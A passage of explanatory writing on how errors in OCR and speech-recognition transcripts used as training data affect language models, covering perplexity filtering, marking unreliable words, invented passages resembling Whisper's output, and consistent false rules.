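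Methods that score text by how hard it is to predict, such as perplexity filters, are therefore more likely to keep the errors that do more damage as context. Even knowing exactly where the errors are may not help if developers use this information only to stop the model from learning to predict them. When Yuan and colleagues did this for the plausible words, it undid none of the damage. Marking the same words as unreliable in the input, so that the model could allow for this when using them as context, undid about 40%. OCR software and speech recognisers often produce confidence scores that could serve as these marks, but the scores would have to be far more accurate than those for the Fongbe transcripts.

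Another of their tests replaced stretches of 32 tokens with text from a language model, after which the original text resumed. These passages resemble the text that Whisper invents during a pause. When they were sampled from the language model's more probable continuations, they raised the loss by 0.009 nats, compared with 0.028 for random tokens in the same places. Fluent invented passages may therefore do less harm than gibberish to a model's general ability to predict text. The test did not measure whether the model learned any false claims from the passages.

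These replacements are still random in that the same word could receive a different substitute each time. But a speech recogniser may make the same mistake with a name in every episode of a podcast. Krestnikov's experiment with consistent false rules is a better guide to such errors.
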